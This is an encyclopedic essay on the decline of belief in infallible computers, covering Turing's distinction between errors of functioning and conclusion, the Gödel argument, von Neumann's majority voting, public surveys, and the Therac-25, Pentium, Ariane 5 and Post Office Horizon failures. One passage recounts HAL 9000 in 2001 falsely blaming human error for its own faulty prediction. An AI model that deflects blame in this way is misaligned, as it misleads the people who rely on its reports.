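# The Decline of the Belief That Machines Are Infallible Reasoners

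## What did it mean to call a computer infallible, and who believed it?

To call a computer infallible was to claim that, unlike a person, it reached its conclusions without error. Philosophers and novelists made this claim about machines that nobody had yet built. Newspapers came close to it when they called the first electronic computers giant brains, and film-makers applied it to imaginary computers. Some of the mathematicians who worked on the real machines rejected it from the start.

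The belief is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the writing about advanced AI, both hopeful and alarmed, describes a machine that reasons far better than people do. Such a machine could still make mistakes. Whether the well-known forecasts depended on a machine that makes none is a disputed historical question, and answering it requires distinguishing several meanings of "infallible".

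### Two kinds of mistake

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing addressed a complaint from sceptics about machine intelligence that "machines cannot make mistakes". *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then listed things that critics thought no machine would ever do, including being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and making mistakes. These critics saw freedom from error as a defect, since the interrogator could set a few sums and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy".

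Turing first answered that a machine programmed to play the game would give some wrong answers on purpose. A sample dialogue earlier in the paper may contain an example. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721, but Turing does not comment on the discrepancy.

His other answer was that the critics had confused two kinds of error. An *error of functioning* is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Turing observed that philosophers like to ignore such faults, and so they talk about "abstract machines", mathematical fictions that by definition cannot break down. The claim that machines never make mistakes is true only of these fictions, and only in the sense that they are free of errors of functioning.

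An *error of conclusion* is a false statement from a machine that is working as designed. It can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A wheel that clicks round through three positions is neither right nor wrong, but a machine that types equations or English sentences can be either. One of Turing's examples was a machine that only types "0 = 1" repeatedly. Another was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from the cases it has met. He thought we should expect this method to produce some false conclusions. An infallible reasoner is one that never makes an error of conclusion, which is a much stronger requirement than never breaking down.

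Programming mistakes are hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The machine follows the instruction and produces a result the programmer didn't want. By Turing's definition this is not an error of functioning, because nothing electrical or mechanical went wrong. The program does depart from its *specification*, a precise statement of what it is supposed to do, and when it prints a falsehood, the machine has made an error of conclusion. Turing did not discuss programming mistakes separately, though they later became the most familiar kind of computer error.

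The confusion was partly excusable, because digital computers really are exact in one respect. Turing explained that their control unit is built so that it must carry out the stored instructions correctly and in the right order. They also jump between clearly separate states, so a slight disturbance does not grow. In the physical world at large, he noted, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Someone who watched a computer multiply ten-digit numbers all day without a mistake had good evidence that it followed its instructions, but no evidence about whether those instructions led to the truth.

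### Validity, soundness and knowing everything that follows

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "Every coin in this drawer is gold; this coin is from the drawer; so this coin is gold" is valid. If one of the coins in the drawer is brass, the argument is still valid but not sound, and its conclusion may be false.

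*Deduction* is reasoning that aims at validity. *Induction* is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and even careful induction from true observations can lead to a false conclusion. Turing's example was an English child who has met only English speakers, concludes that everybody speaks English, and decides that it is silly to learn French.

Perfect deduction passes truth along from premises to conclusions. It does not supply any. A machine that never took an invalid step would still print falsehoods if somebody gave it false premises, and it would have no way to learn about the world beyond those premises unless it also used induction, which can fail. So the infallible reasoner is at home in mathematics, where people can lay down the premises in advance, and nearly nowhere else. (Even in mathematics there is a catch, which Turing knew about and which comes up below.)

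*Logical omniscience* is a different idealisation, often paired with infallibility. A logically omniscient reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to the fallacy of assuming that as soon as a mind learns a fact, it also knows all the fact's consequences. He allowed that the assumption is often useful, but complained that people forget it is false and then see no merit in merely working out consequences, which is most of what a computer does. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and determine, for each position, whether White can force a win, but nobody learns all those answers by reading the page.

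A machine can be infallible without being omniscient. If it prints nothing, it never makes an error, but it also provides no knowledge. Omniscience doesn't guarantee infallibility either, because a machine that derived every consequence of a false axiom would be omniscient about what follows from that axiom and still be constantly wrong.

### From Leibniz to HAL

In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, the historian Grabiner (1986) traces the question of whether a machine can think to the seventeenth century. The hope of reasoning without error by mechanical means is about as old. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who built a calculating machine, also wanted an exact symbolic language for all human thought, though he never produced one. Two philosophers who disagreed could then take up their pens like accountants and say "let us calculate" instead of arguing. Leibniz was hoping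 for reliable deduction and, much more ambitiously, for shared premises, since the philosophers would first have to agree on how to write their subject down.

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in Victorian England, encountered the popular form of the belief. In his 1864 memoirs he recalled that members of both Houses of Parliament had asked him whether the machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. He said he could not understand the confusion of ideas behind such a question. People usually tell the story as a joke about politicians, but it also shows that Babbage took for granted, as his questioners did not, that the machine was exact only in working with the figures it was given and that someone else had to make sure those figures were right.

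The novelist George Eliot put the belief into words in 1879, in a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* that the web essay *AI Doomerism in 1879* reprints in full. After seeing a machine in the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns and throws out the light ones, her narrator wonders whether steel creatures will one day replace humanity and do with "infallible exactness" what people do in a slovenly and approximate way. Later he imagines a parliament of machines whose motions are "infallible in logic". Eliot also separates validity from soundness. The narrator mentions a machine for drawing the right conclusion, probably a reference to the "logical piano" that the economist William Stanley Jevons had built a decade earlier, and expects its makers to improve it into "an automaton for finding true premises". Leibniz's scheme needed the same leap, but Eliot's tone is satirical.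 When his friend Trost asks whose premises these are, the narrator answers that nobody really holds them and that they seem to be floating about in the air. The chapter is therefore good evidence that educated Victorians could recognise the idea, but not that they believed it.

Electronic computers were real machines that people could believe infallible. American newspapers called the ENIAC, which its builders showed to the press in 1946, an electronic brain, and in 1949 the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley published a popular book called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. Natale and Ballatore's *Imagining the thinking machine* describes the thinking machine of the 1950s to the early 1970s as a powerful cultural myth that grew up alongside AI research. In a 1993 article on "the myth of the awesome thinking machine", C. Dianne Martin blamed much of the myth on early press coverage and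 its metaphors. When a "giant" brain correctly did a day's arithmetic in seconds, it was easy to infer that the machine was never wrong, although the brain metaphor doesn't imply this, since brains often make mistakes.

Some writers worried less about the machines than about the people who would defer to them. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, reported a fear that the neat, clean decisions of computers would tempt people to give up their own judgement. The idea had already appeared in fiction. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey of computers in science fiction, included a story about people who treat one as a "machine god".

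The best-known infallible computer is HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL tells a television interviewer that computers of its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". It then predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail, but the crew find nothing wrong with the part, and a twin computer on Earth disagrees with the prediction. HAL blames human error. The story works only if the audience knows the claim of infallibility and is ready to see it proved wrong. Much fiction about computers introduces the belief in order to overturn it, so it is hard to tell from these films and stories what their audiences thought.

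### What people told the survey-takers

One large early survey should be better evidence. In 1963, Robert S. Lee of IBM had interviewers ask Americans about the electronic computer. The trade magazine Datamation published his account in December 1966, with a summary that mentions 3,000 personal interviews and public unease over the computer's "purported ability to think". A fuller academic version followed in 1970.

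Lee found two attitudes: people saw computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines", as Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) later worded them. The two were statistically independent, according to the summary of Lee in Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986). How strongly someone saw the computer as a useful tool did little to predict whether they also saw it as awesome and autonomous, and many people could hold both views.

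A person could be in awe of computers without believing them infallible. Noble and O'Connor reprint fifteen statements about technology from Lee and one other study, and the dated wording of several ("electronic brain machines", "man-in-space") suggests that they came from Lee. One is "These machines can make important decisions better than people." Another is that computers can make serious mistakes because they leave out the human factor. A respondent could agree with both without contradiction. None of the fifteen is about whether a computer's conclusions are always true.

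In April 1984, Noble and O'Connor put the fifteen statements to users of a computerised library catalogue at an Australian university and kept 271 sets of answers. Low scores appear to mean agreement, since the statement that computers matter to the space programme has the lowest average, at 1.8. On that reading, respondents most firmly rejected the claim that machines make important decisions better than people, which averaged 5.8. The claim about serious mistakes averaged 4.1 and had the widest spread of answers. Noble and O'Connor also found that the answers formed one cluster of distrust and another of enthusiasm. Belief that machines make better decisions was weakly, and almost equally, associated with both. Some people seem to have found that idea exciting and others sinister, which suggests that a person could credit machines with superior judgement without admiring them. The respondents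 were library users in one town, two decades after Lee's fieldwork, so little can be inferred from the result about the America of 1963.

Other surveys from the period suggest that the public had mixed and sometimes confused ideas about computers. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), produced by the Social Survey Research Centre for the Canadian government, found that 70 per cent of people expected computers to cause unemployment, or to make serious errors by ignoring human factors. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) covered 300 adults and 543 young people in the United States and Germany, questioned during 1975. A quarter of the adults and 31 per cent of the young people thought computers were beyond the understanding of the typical person. According to the write-up in the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing*, many respondents were also wrong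 about whether machines or people cause computer mistakes. Morrison repeated Lee's survey with Australian students and found that the strongest pattern in the answers was now a cluster of worries about jobs, dehumanisation and control over people's lives, rather than the view of the computer as a beneficial tool. Noble and O'Connor note that these worries included fears about the computer's reliability.

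The evidence for a widespread belief in infallible machines comes more from metaphors and film dialogue than from interviews. It looks weaker still for the people who bought and ran computers, who in 1966 were shopping for lower error rates. In the issue of Datamation that carried Lee's article, the makers of an optical reader advertised that it would cut errors from a typist's one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. In another advertisement, a tape manufacturer warned that one microscopic particle on a tape was enough to cause an error.

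### Turing's dissent

Turing had rejected the ideal of an infallible machine before there was a working modern computer. He wrote in a 1945 design report, which Jack Copeland quotes in the collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and gave chess as the likely field. Copeland suggests he meant search by rules of thumb, which finds good answers quickly but sometimes finds bad ones. Turing generalized the point in a London lecture two years later: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several mathematical theorems amount to almost exactly that.

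The theorems concern questions that no machine can always answer correctly. Turing's example starts with any machine M that answers questions of the form "Will machine X ever answer 'Yes' to anything?" A second machine, D, contains a copy of M and runs it on the question of whether D will ever answer "Yes". D answers "Yes" if the copy replies "No", and stays silent forever if the copy replies "Yes". Any answer M gives about D is therefore wrong, and M can avoid the error only by never replying. The same construction works against every machine of this kind, however large or fast, so each one must sometimes answer wrongly or fail to answer.

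An infallible reasoner is possible in mathematics, but it has to leave some questions unanswered.

Critics turned these results into an argument against machine intelligence, which Turing called the mathematical objection. The logician Emil Post had framed a version as early as 1921. The form that became famous is the one that the Oxford philosopher John Lucas published in 1961, using a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. It runs roughly like this:

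1. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so some formal system F, a set of axioms with rules of inference, covers everything that it can prove.
2. Suppose F is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, and is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write down a statement G which amounts to "F does not prove G", and he showed that F indeed does not prove it.
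3. A human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that this machine cannot, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine that anyone proposes.
5. Therefore the human mind is not a machine.

The argument is weakest in its second step, which supposes that F is consistent. An inconsistent system of the ordinary kind proves every statement, including G, and then G is false. The mathematician therefore knows that G is true only by knowing that F is consistent. That may be reasonable for a small system written out by hand, but nobody has shown how anyone could know it for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Hilary Putnam had made this objection to an earlier argument of this type in 1960. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the mathematician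 cannot rely on F to establish it.

Turing had answered this objection more than a decade before Lucas wrote. The objection assumes a machine that makes no mistakes. In a 1948 report, Turing noted that the limits apply only if occasional wrong results are unacceptable, and he denied that intelligence requires being free of mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and their colleagues overlook these and give them another chance. Turing asked for the same "fair play" for machines. In 1950 he added that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect escapes the limits. He also pointed out that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and that there might be a cleverer one.

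Lucas saw that human error posed a difficulty, and answered that people's inconsistencies are slips, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and not part of how they mean to reason. In Turing's terms, he reclassified human errors of conclusion as errors of functioning. That is plausible for a dropped minus sign, but much less plausible for the error of Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, who chose his axioms with great care and stood by them for years until Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that they were inconsistent. Frege was reasoning at his best, at the edge of what anyone understood, which is where Turing thought mistakes should be expected. In a radio talk of about 1951, Turing called the danger of error "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method.

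The physicist Roger Penrose revived the Gödel argument in books of 1989 and 1994, and philosophers still discuss it. Copeland observes that if the argument works, it shows that the mind is neither an ordinary computer nor any of a wide range of more powerful imaginary machines, and it is then hard to say what scientific account of the mind is left. Penrose accepts that the argument rules out these other machines too. Both Lucas and the critics of 1950 needed to assume infallible machines in order to argue that machines fall short of minds. Lucas assumed a machine that never contradicts itself, and the critics assumed one that could not get a sum wrong.

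In the radio talk, Turing granted that whatever a theorem-testing machine does "can be relied upon" unless it breaks down, while the mathematician makes a certain proportion of mistakes. But he hoped for machines that would learn from experience, and he remarked in the 1950 paper that a process a machine has learnt never gives complete certainty of result. He expected these machines to "make mistakes at times" and occasionally say something new and interesting. He ended the radio talk with one of the earliest forecasts of machine supremacy, in which these fallible machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control.

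### How small errors add up, and how voting reduces them

A reasoner's error rate matters more when its reasoning takes more steps. Suppose each step is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. A chain of 69 steps then has about an even chance of coming out right, and a chain of 100 steps has a chance of 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For the 100-step chain to come out right 99 per cent of the time, each step must fail only about once in 10,000 times.

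If a task has *n* steps and each has a one in *n* chance of failing, the chance of finishing without an error is about 37 per cent for any large *n*. A computer that takes a million steps in a calculation therefore needs an error rate far below one in a million to be reliable, and any reasoner that works through long chains of steps has the same problem.

These assumptions are too pessimistic, though. Real errors are often harmless, and checking helps a great deal. If somebody catches and repairs nine out of ten errors as they occur, the failure rate for each step drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the 100-step chain comes out right about 90 per cent of the time.

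John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped shape the design of the modern computer, asked how far checking could go if the checking equipment was also fallible. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, he set out to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. His simplest device was a majority vote, in which three components do the same job and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. Suppose each component errs independently with probability ε. The vote goes wrong if exactly two components err, with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), or if all three do, with probability ε³. If ε is 1 per cent, the total is 0.000298, or about 0.03 per cent, so three such components with a perfect voter make roughly one thirty-fourth as many errors as a single component.

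No voter is perfect, and if the voter also errs 1 per cent of the time, the result is wrong about 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single component with no vote. Voting helps only over many stages. Suppose that the machine votes again at each stage, on three signals that have each come through a separate vote. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability η and the voter with probability ε, the outgoing signal is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). With ε at 1 per cent, signals that start out wrong 10 per cent of the time are wrong 3.7 per cent of the time after one vote, 1.4 per cent after two and 1.1 per cent after three. The error rate then settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many stages follow. Errors therefore do not accumulate as they would in a plain chain, provided that the voters err less than one time in six. This requires a great deal of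 duplicate equipment. Von Neumann went on to describe schemes with large bundles of parallel wires that could reduce the error rate much further.

All of this depends on the components failing independently. If all their errors have a shared cause, voting does not reduce them. Suppose that a tenth of each component's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a dip in the power supply. The vote is then unanimous and wrong. The overall error rate is about 0.12 per cent, four times what it was with independent errors, and adding components cannot bring it below the 0.1 per cent that the shared cause contributes.

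Voting among copies of a machine works well against errors of functioning, because stray particles and worn-out valves mostly affect one component at a time. It can't catch a mistake in the program or a false figure in the input that all the copies share. Three perfect copies of Turing's machine that types "0 = 1" would agree on every line, so a vote would not detect the error.

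## What did software failures do to trust in computers?

A *bug* is a mistake in a program or design, such as a plus sign typed in place of a minus sign, that makes a computer produce wrong results even though it follows its instructions exactly. Software failures could therefore have taught people that a machine in perfect working order can still be wrong. Programmers knew this by the 1960s, but others were slower to accept it, partly because people could usually trace a failure to a human mistake.

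### What programmers already knew

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee sponsored a conference on "software engineering" in Garmisch, Germany. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records the discussions, in which several participants described large programming projects as being in crisis. Two of them, E. E. David and A. G. Fraser, were alarmed by the "seemingly unavoidable fallibility of large software", because a malfunction could now be a matter of life and death. Kenneth Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and pointed out that payroll programs and sorting routines worked well enough. Hellige (2006) argues that the organisers greatly exaggerated the crisis and used it to promote their own remedies. The two sides disagreed about how bad things were, but neither view depended on large programs being free of mistakes.

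The software engineer David Parnas later explained why such mistakes are so hard to remove. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) compared programs with the products of older engineering fields. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly further, so an engineer can test a few loads and predict the results for those in between. A program has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity, so changing one digit of the input can send it down a path that nobody has tried. Turing had attributed the exactness of digital computers to their separate states, because small disturbances do not grow in them. But separate states also make it hard to infer from a thousand correct results that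 the next one will be correct.

Parnas described programming as a trial-and-error craft. Companies release software once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy managers, and users then find more. The armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter to make repairs, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. This approach would not work for a missile defence system, because nobody could rehearse a nuclear war, the enemy would choose the decoys, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct the program. Parnas also doubted that mathematical proof could replace trial and error, since nobody could write a specification worth trusting. He concluded that even if the software were correct, nobody would ever have good grounds for believing it was.

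McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, rejected this in a draft letter that July. He wrote that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines and had worked from the moment the company turned it on, while an official report had estimated that missile defence would need 6 to 10 million instructions. He also argued that simulated battles could be harder than a real attack, and that computers could check proofs that parts of the program were correct. A *Statement on SDI* in his files from the following month adds that no principle of computer science rules out ten million correct lines of code. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986), by the government-appointed Eastport Study Group, also judged the software to be within reach of technology that could arrive in the next several years.

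McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out a very large correct program, but Parnas's conclusion was about what would justify confidence in one. The telephone network is a poor comparison on that point because customers test it with millions of calls a day and engineers can repair it when it fails. Even so, in January 1990 a mistake in an update to AT&T's switching software caused exchanges to disable one another, and about half of the company's long-distance calls failed for nine hours. The United States never built the system Reagan described, so nobody tested either prediction.

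### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled cancer treatment machine called the Therac-25 gave six people massive overdoses of radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, had installed eleven of the machines in the United States and Canada. Leveson's *Medical Devices* describes the accidents in detail.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the patient's skin. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam with about a hundred times the current at a metal target, and a metal cone evened out the rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The great danger was that the strong beam might fire without the target and cone in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks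 to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

On 21 March 1986 a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment, a dose of 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the slip, changed it to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other settings. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready, so she turned it on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. Such pauses were routine (a therapist at another clinic counted an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days), and she pressed the key to proceed.

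The patient felt as if somebody had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, and he died five months after the accident.

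*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the overdose to a timing error. Once the operator reached the bottom of the screen, one part of the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets and missed any correction she typed during that time. Another part did read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired a beam at X-ray strength with no target or cone in front of it. An operator who typed slowly would never have triggered the fault. The dose reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the measuring instruments.

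AECL sent engineers, who tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The company suggested that the man had suffered an electric shock, but an independent engineering firm found no electrical fault. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and within days it gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the malfunction by typing fast enough.

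Belief in the machine may not fully explain AECL's response, because the company also had commercial reasons to deny that its product was dangerous. By the time of the Tyler accident, it had learned of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, and a suspected one in Yakima, Washington, both described by Leveson and Turner, and it was facing a lawsuit over another in Georgia. AECL's own safety analysis from March 1983, before any accident, is better evidence of what its engineers believed. The analysis excluded any remaining mistakes in the software and counted only what Turing called errors of functioning, which it attributed to faulty components and random disturbances such as stray alpha particles. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

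Leveson thinks this was typical, and describes a feeling among people outside the software profession that software "will not or cannot fail". The Therac-25's record encouraged this feeling, since its software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anybody. The Therac-20 had the same bug, but its hardware locks prevented injuries, and nobody noticed the bug until after the Therac-25 accidents.

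### The Pentium division flaw

The Pentium case was different because the mistake was in the computer's arithmetic. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several personal computers to study twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. His results were inconsistent. According to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, he first blamed his own programs, then the compiler and operating system, then the circuitry around the processor, and only then the Pentium chip. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) dates the first discrepancy to 13 June. He was certain of the cause on 22 October, after testing a third Pentium, one on display in an office supply shop.

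Nicely had good reason to suspect the chip last. He estimated that software was between a thousand and a million times more likely than the processor to cause a wrong result on a Pentium, and he found a bug in the compiler during his search.

The best-known example of the flaw is the division of 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.333820449, but a flawed Pentium gave 1.333739068. Multiplying the wrong answer by 3,145,727 and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 leaves 256 instead of zero. Tim Coe, an engineer at a company other than Intel, found this pair of numbers by reconstructing Intel's division method from other people's lists of errors. He didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop to test them on one.

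The chip used a fast form of long division. At each step it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 cells, using only the first few binary digits of the divisor and of the remainder. This normally works because the next digit can be negative and correct a digit that was slightly too large, much as 29 can be written as three tens minus one. But five cells contained 0 instead of 2. When a division reached one of those cells, the chip subtracted nothing instead of twice the divisor, and the remainder became too large for later steps to correct.

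Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving the entries out of the table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmlessly. He attributed the gap instead to a mathematical mistake in how the designers had defined the table. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, points out that ordinary testing was likely to miss the flaw. Engineers who believe that no division can reach a table cell will not write a test for it, and a proof checked by hand may only make them more confident in the mistake.

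The flaw affected about one in nine billion random divisions. Intel estimated that the average user would encounter it once in 27,000 years, which implies that such a user did about 900 divisions a day. Pratt calculated that a chip doing nothing but division would encounter it every 75 minutes, and showed that it was far more common with some kinds of data. When he subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results by one another, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million.

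Intel had found the flaw in its own tests months before Nicely reported it, and at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed them. After newspapers and television took up the story and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, Intel agreed in December 1994 to replace any flawed chip, and set aside $475 million. Nicely thought Intel was largely right that the flaw posed little risk to most users, but customers were angry, which suggests they still expected a processor to divide correctly. They treated the Pentium as a defective product, and a replacement chip satisfied them.

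### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The chain of events in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) began with a piece of software that no longer had any purpose:

1. Before launch, a guidance unit works out which way is up and which way is north. On the older Ariane 4, engineers let this calculation run on for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept the software because it had worked well.
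2. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4. One number in the calculation, which depended on that speed, grew much larger than on any earlier flight.
3. The program tried to convert this number into a 16-bit signed integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed.
4. The specification required the unit to report any such failure and shut down, so it did.
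5. The main computer tried to switch to the backup unit, which had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. It contained the same software and had received similar data.
6. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the forces of the air tore it apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of failure but protected only four, to save computing time. They reasoned that the other three had physical limits or a large margin of safety, but on Ariane 5 this was wrong for one of them. No test of the guidance unit used the new rocket's trajectory.

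The backup failed because both units ran the same program and so shared the same mistake. Voting between computers is useless against a shared mistake for the same reason. The Board traced the use of identical software to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, and criticised the view that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault". It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

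### Who took the blame

These failures did not necessarily end the belief that machines reason without error, because people could blame the programmers. Parnas complained in 1985 that the public had heard of only a few software failures and might regard them as exceptions caused by "inept programmers", when he said even the best programmers could not avoid them. Blaming the programmers is partly correct, since the computers in the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 did what their programs specified, and people had written those programs. People could easily conclude that a computer with the right instructions would always be right. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro later cited bugs as a reason to let machines do the programming.

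Bugs show that a computer's output can be false, but people can still believe that a machine would reason perfectly if it weren't given bad instructions. Somebody could read about all three disasters and lose respect for engineers without losing any for computers. Whether the fault belonged to the machine or its programmers made no difference to the patient in Tyler or to the people who went to prison because of an accounting system.

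### The Post Office and the law's trust in computers

From 1999 the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of these branches, soon reported shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office held them responsible for the missing money. Many paid from their savings, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting. Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Some went to prison, including Seema Misra, who was pregnant when a judge sentenced her in 2010. The public inquiry into the scandal reported in 2025 that at least 13 people might have killed themselves because of it.

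One of Horizon's bugs, which came to light in 2015, could make money appear to go missing. When a clerk in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. The branch's accounts then showed £24,000 that did not exist.

A change in the law made such errors harder to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office was among those who complained that prosecutions might fail on technical grounds. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, partly because it accepted that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or result from wrong data being entered.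 After the repeal took effect in 2000, courts applied an older presumption about mechanical instruments and assumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

That presumption makes some sense for a speedometer or traffic lights, where the main danger is that something has broken. But a computer can work perfectly and still run a program with a bug in it, so the presumption confuses errors of functioning with errors of conclusion. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* describes the rule as presuming both that computers work correctly and that evidence generated by software is accurate, unless there is evidence to the contrary. English law thus adopted almost exactly the assumption about software that the Ariane inquiry had rejected four years earlier.

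A defendant could in principle overturn the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and knew about bugs that the defendants did not. In 2019 a High Court judge, hearing a claim by 555 people, found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's defence of the system to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

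The government then reconsidered the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views from 21 January to 15 April. Probable Futures, an academic project, proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and applying three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems. The ministry was cautious. According to the computing society BCS, it attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which it said changing the presumption could not prevent. Withholding evidence was certainly a large part of the problem, but it did more damage because the law required defendants to produce evidence against the presumption.

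The stricter rule did not guarantee justice either. Section 69 was still in force in the 1990s, when subpostmasters were convicted in cases involving Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program. Subpostmasters are now trying to overturn those convictions too. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that the Post Office was opposing an appeal and that an influential group had told it there was a clear case that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

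On 9 September 2026 the web page for the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still labelled "Closed call for evidence", a label the government's website normally replaces when ministers publish a response. The government that had asked for the evidence had left office by then, and the legal presumption that computers work correctly apparently remained in place.

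### Experiments on trust

Psychologists have studied how people respond to fallible machines whose results they can check. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft and watch a set of gauges. Half the students had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. The experimenters told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

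On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The researchers called this tendency to rely on a computer instead of checking carefully *automation bias*. People can show it without believing that computers are infallible, since the students knew that theirs was not. They may have wanted to save effort.

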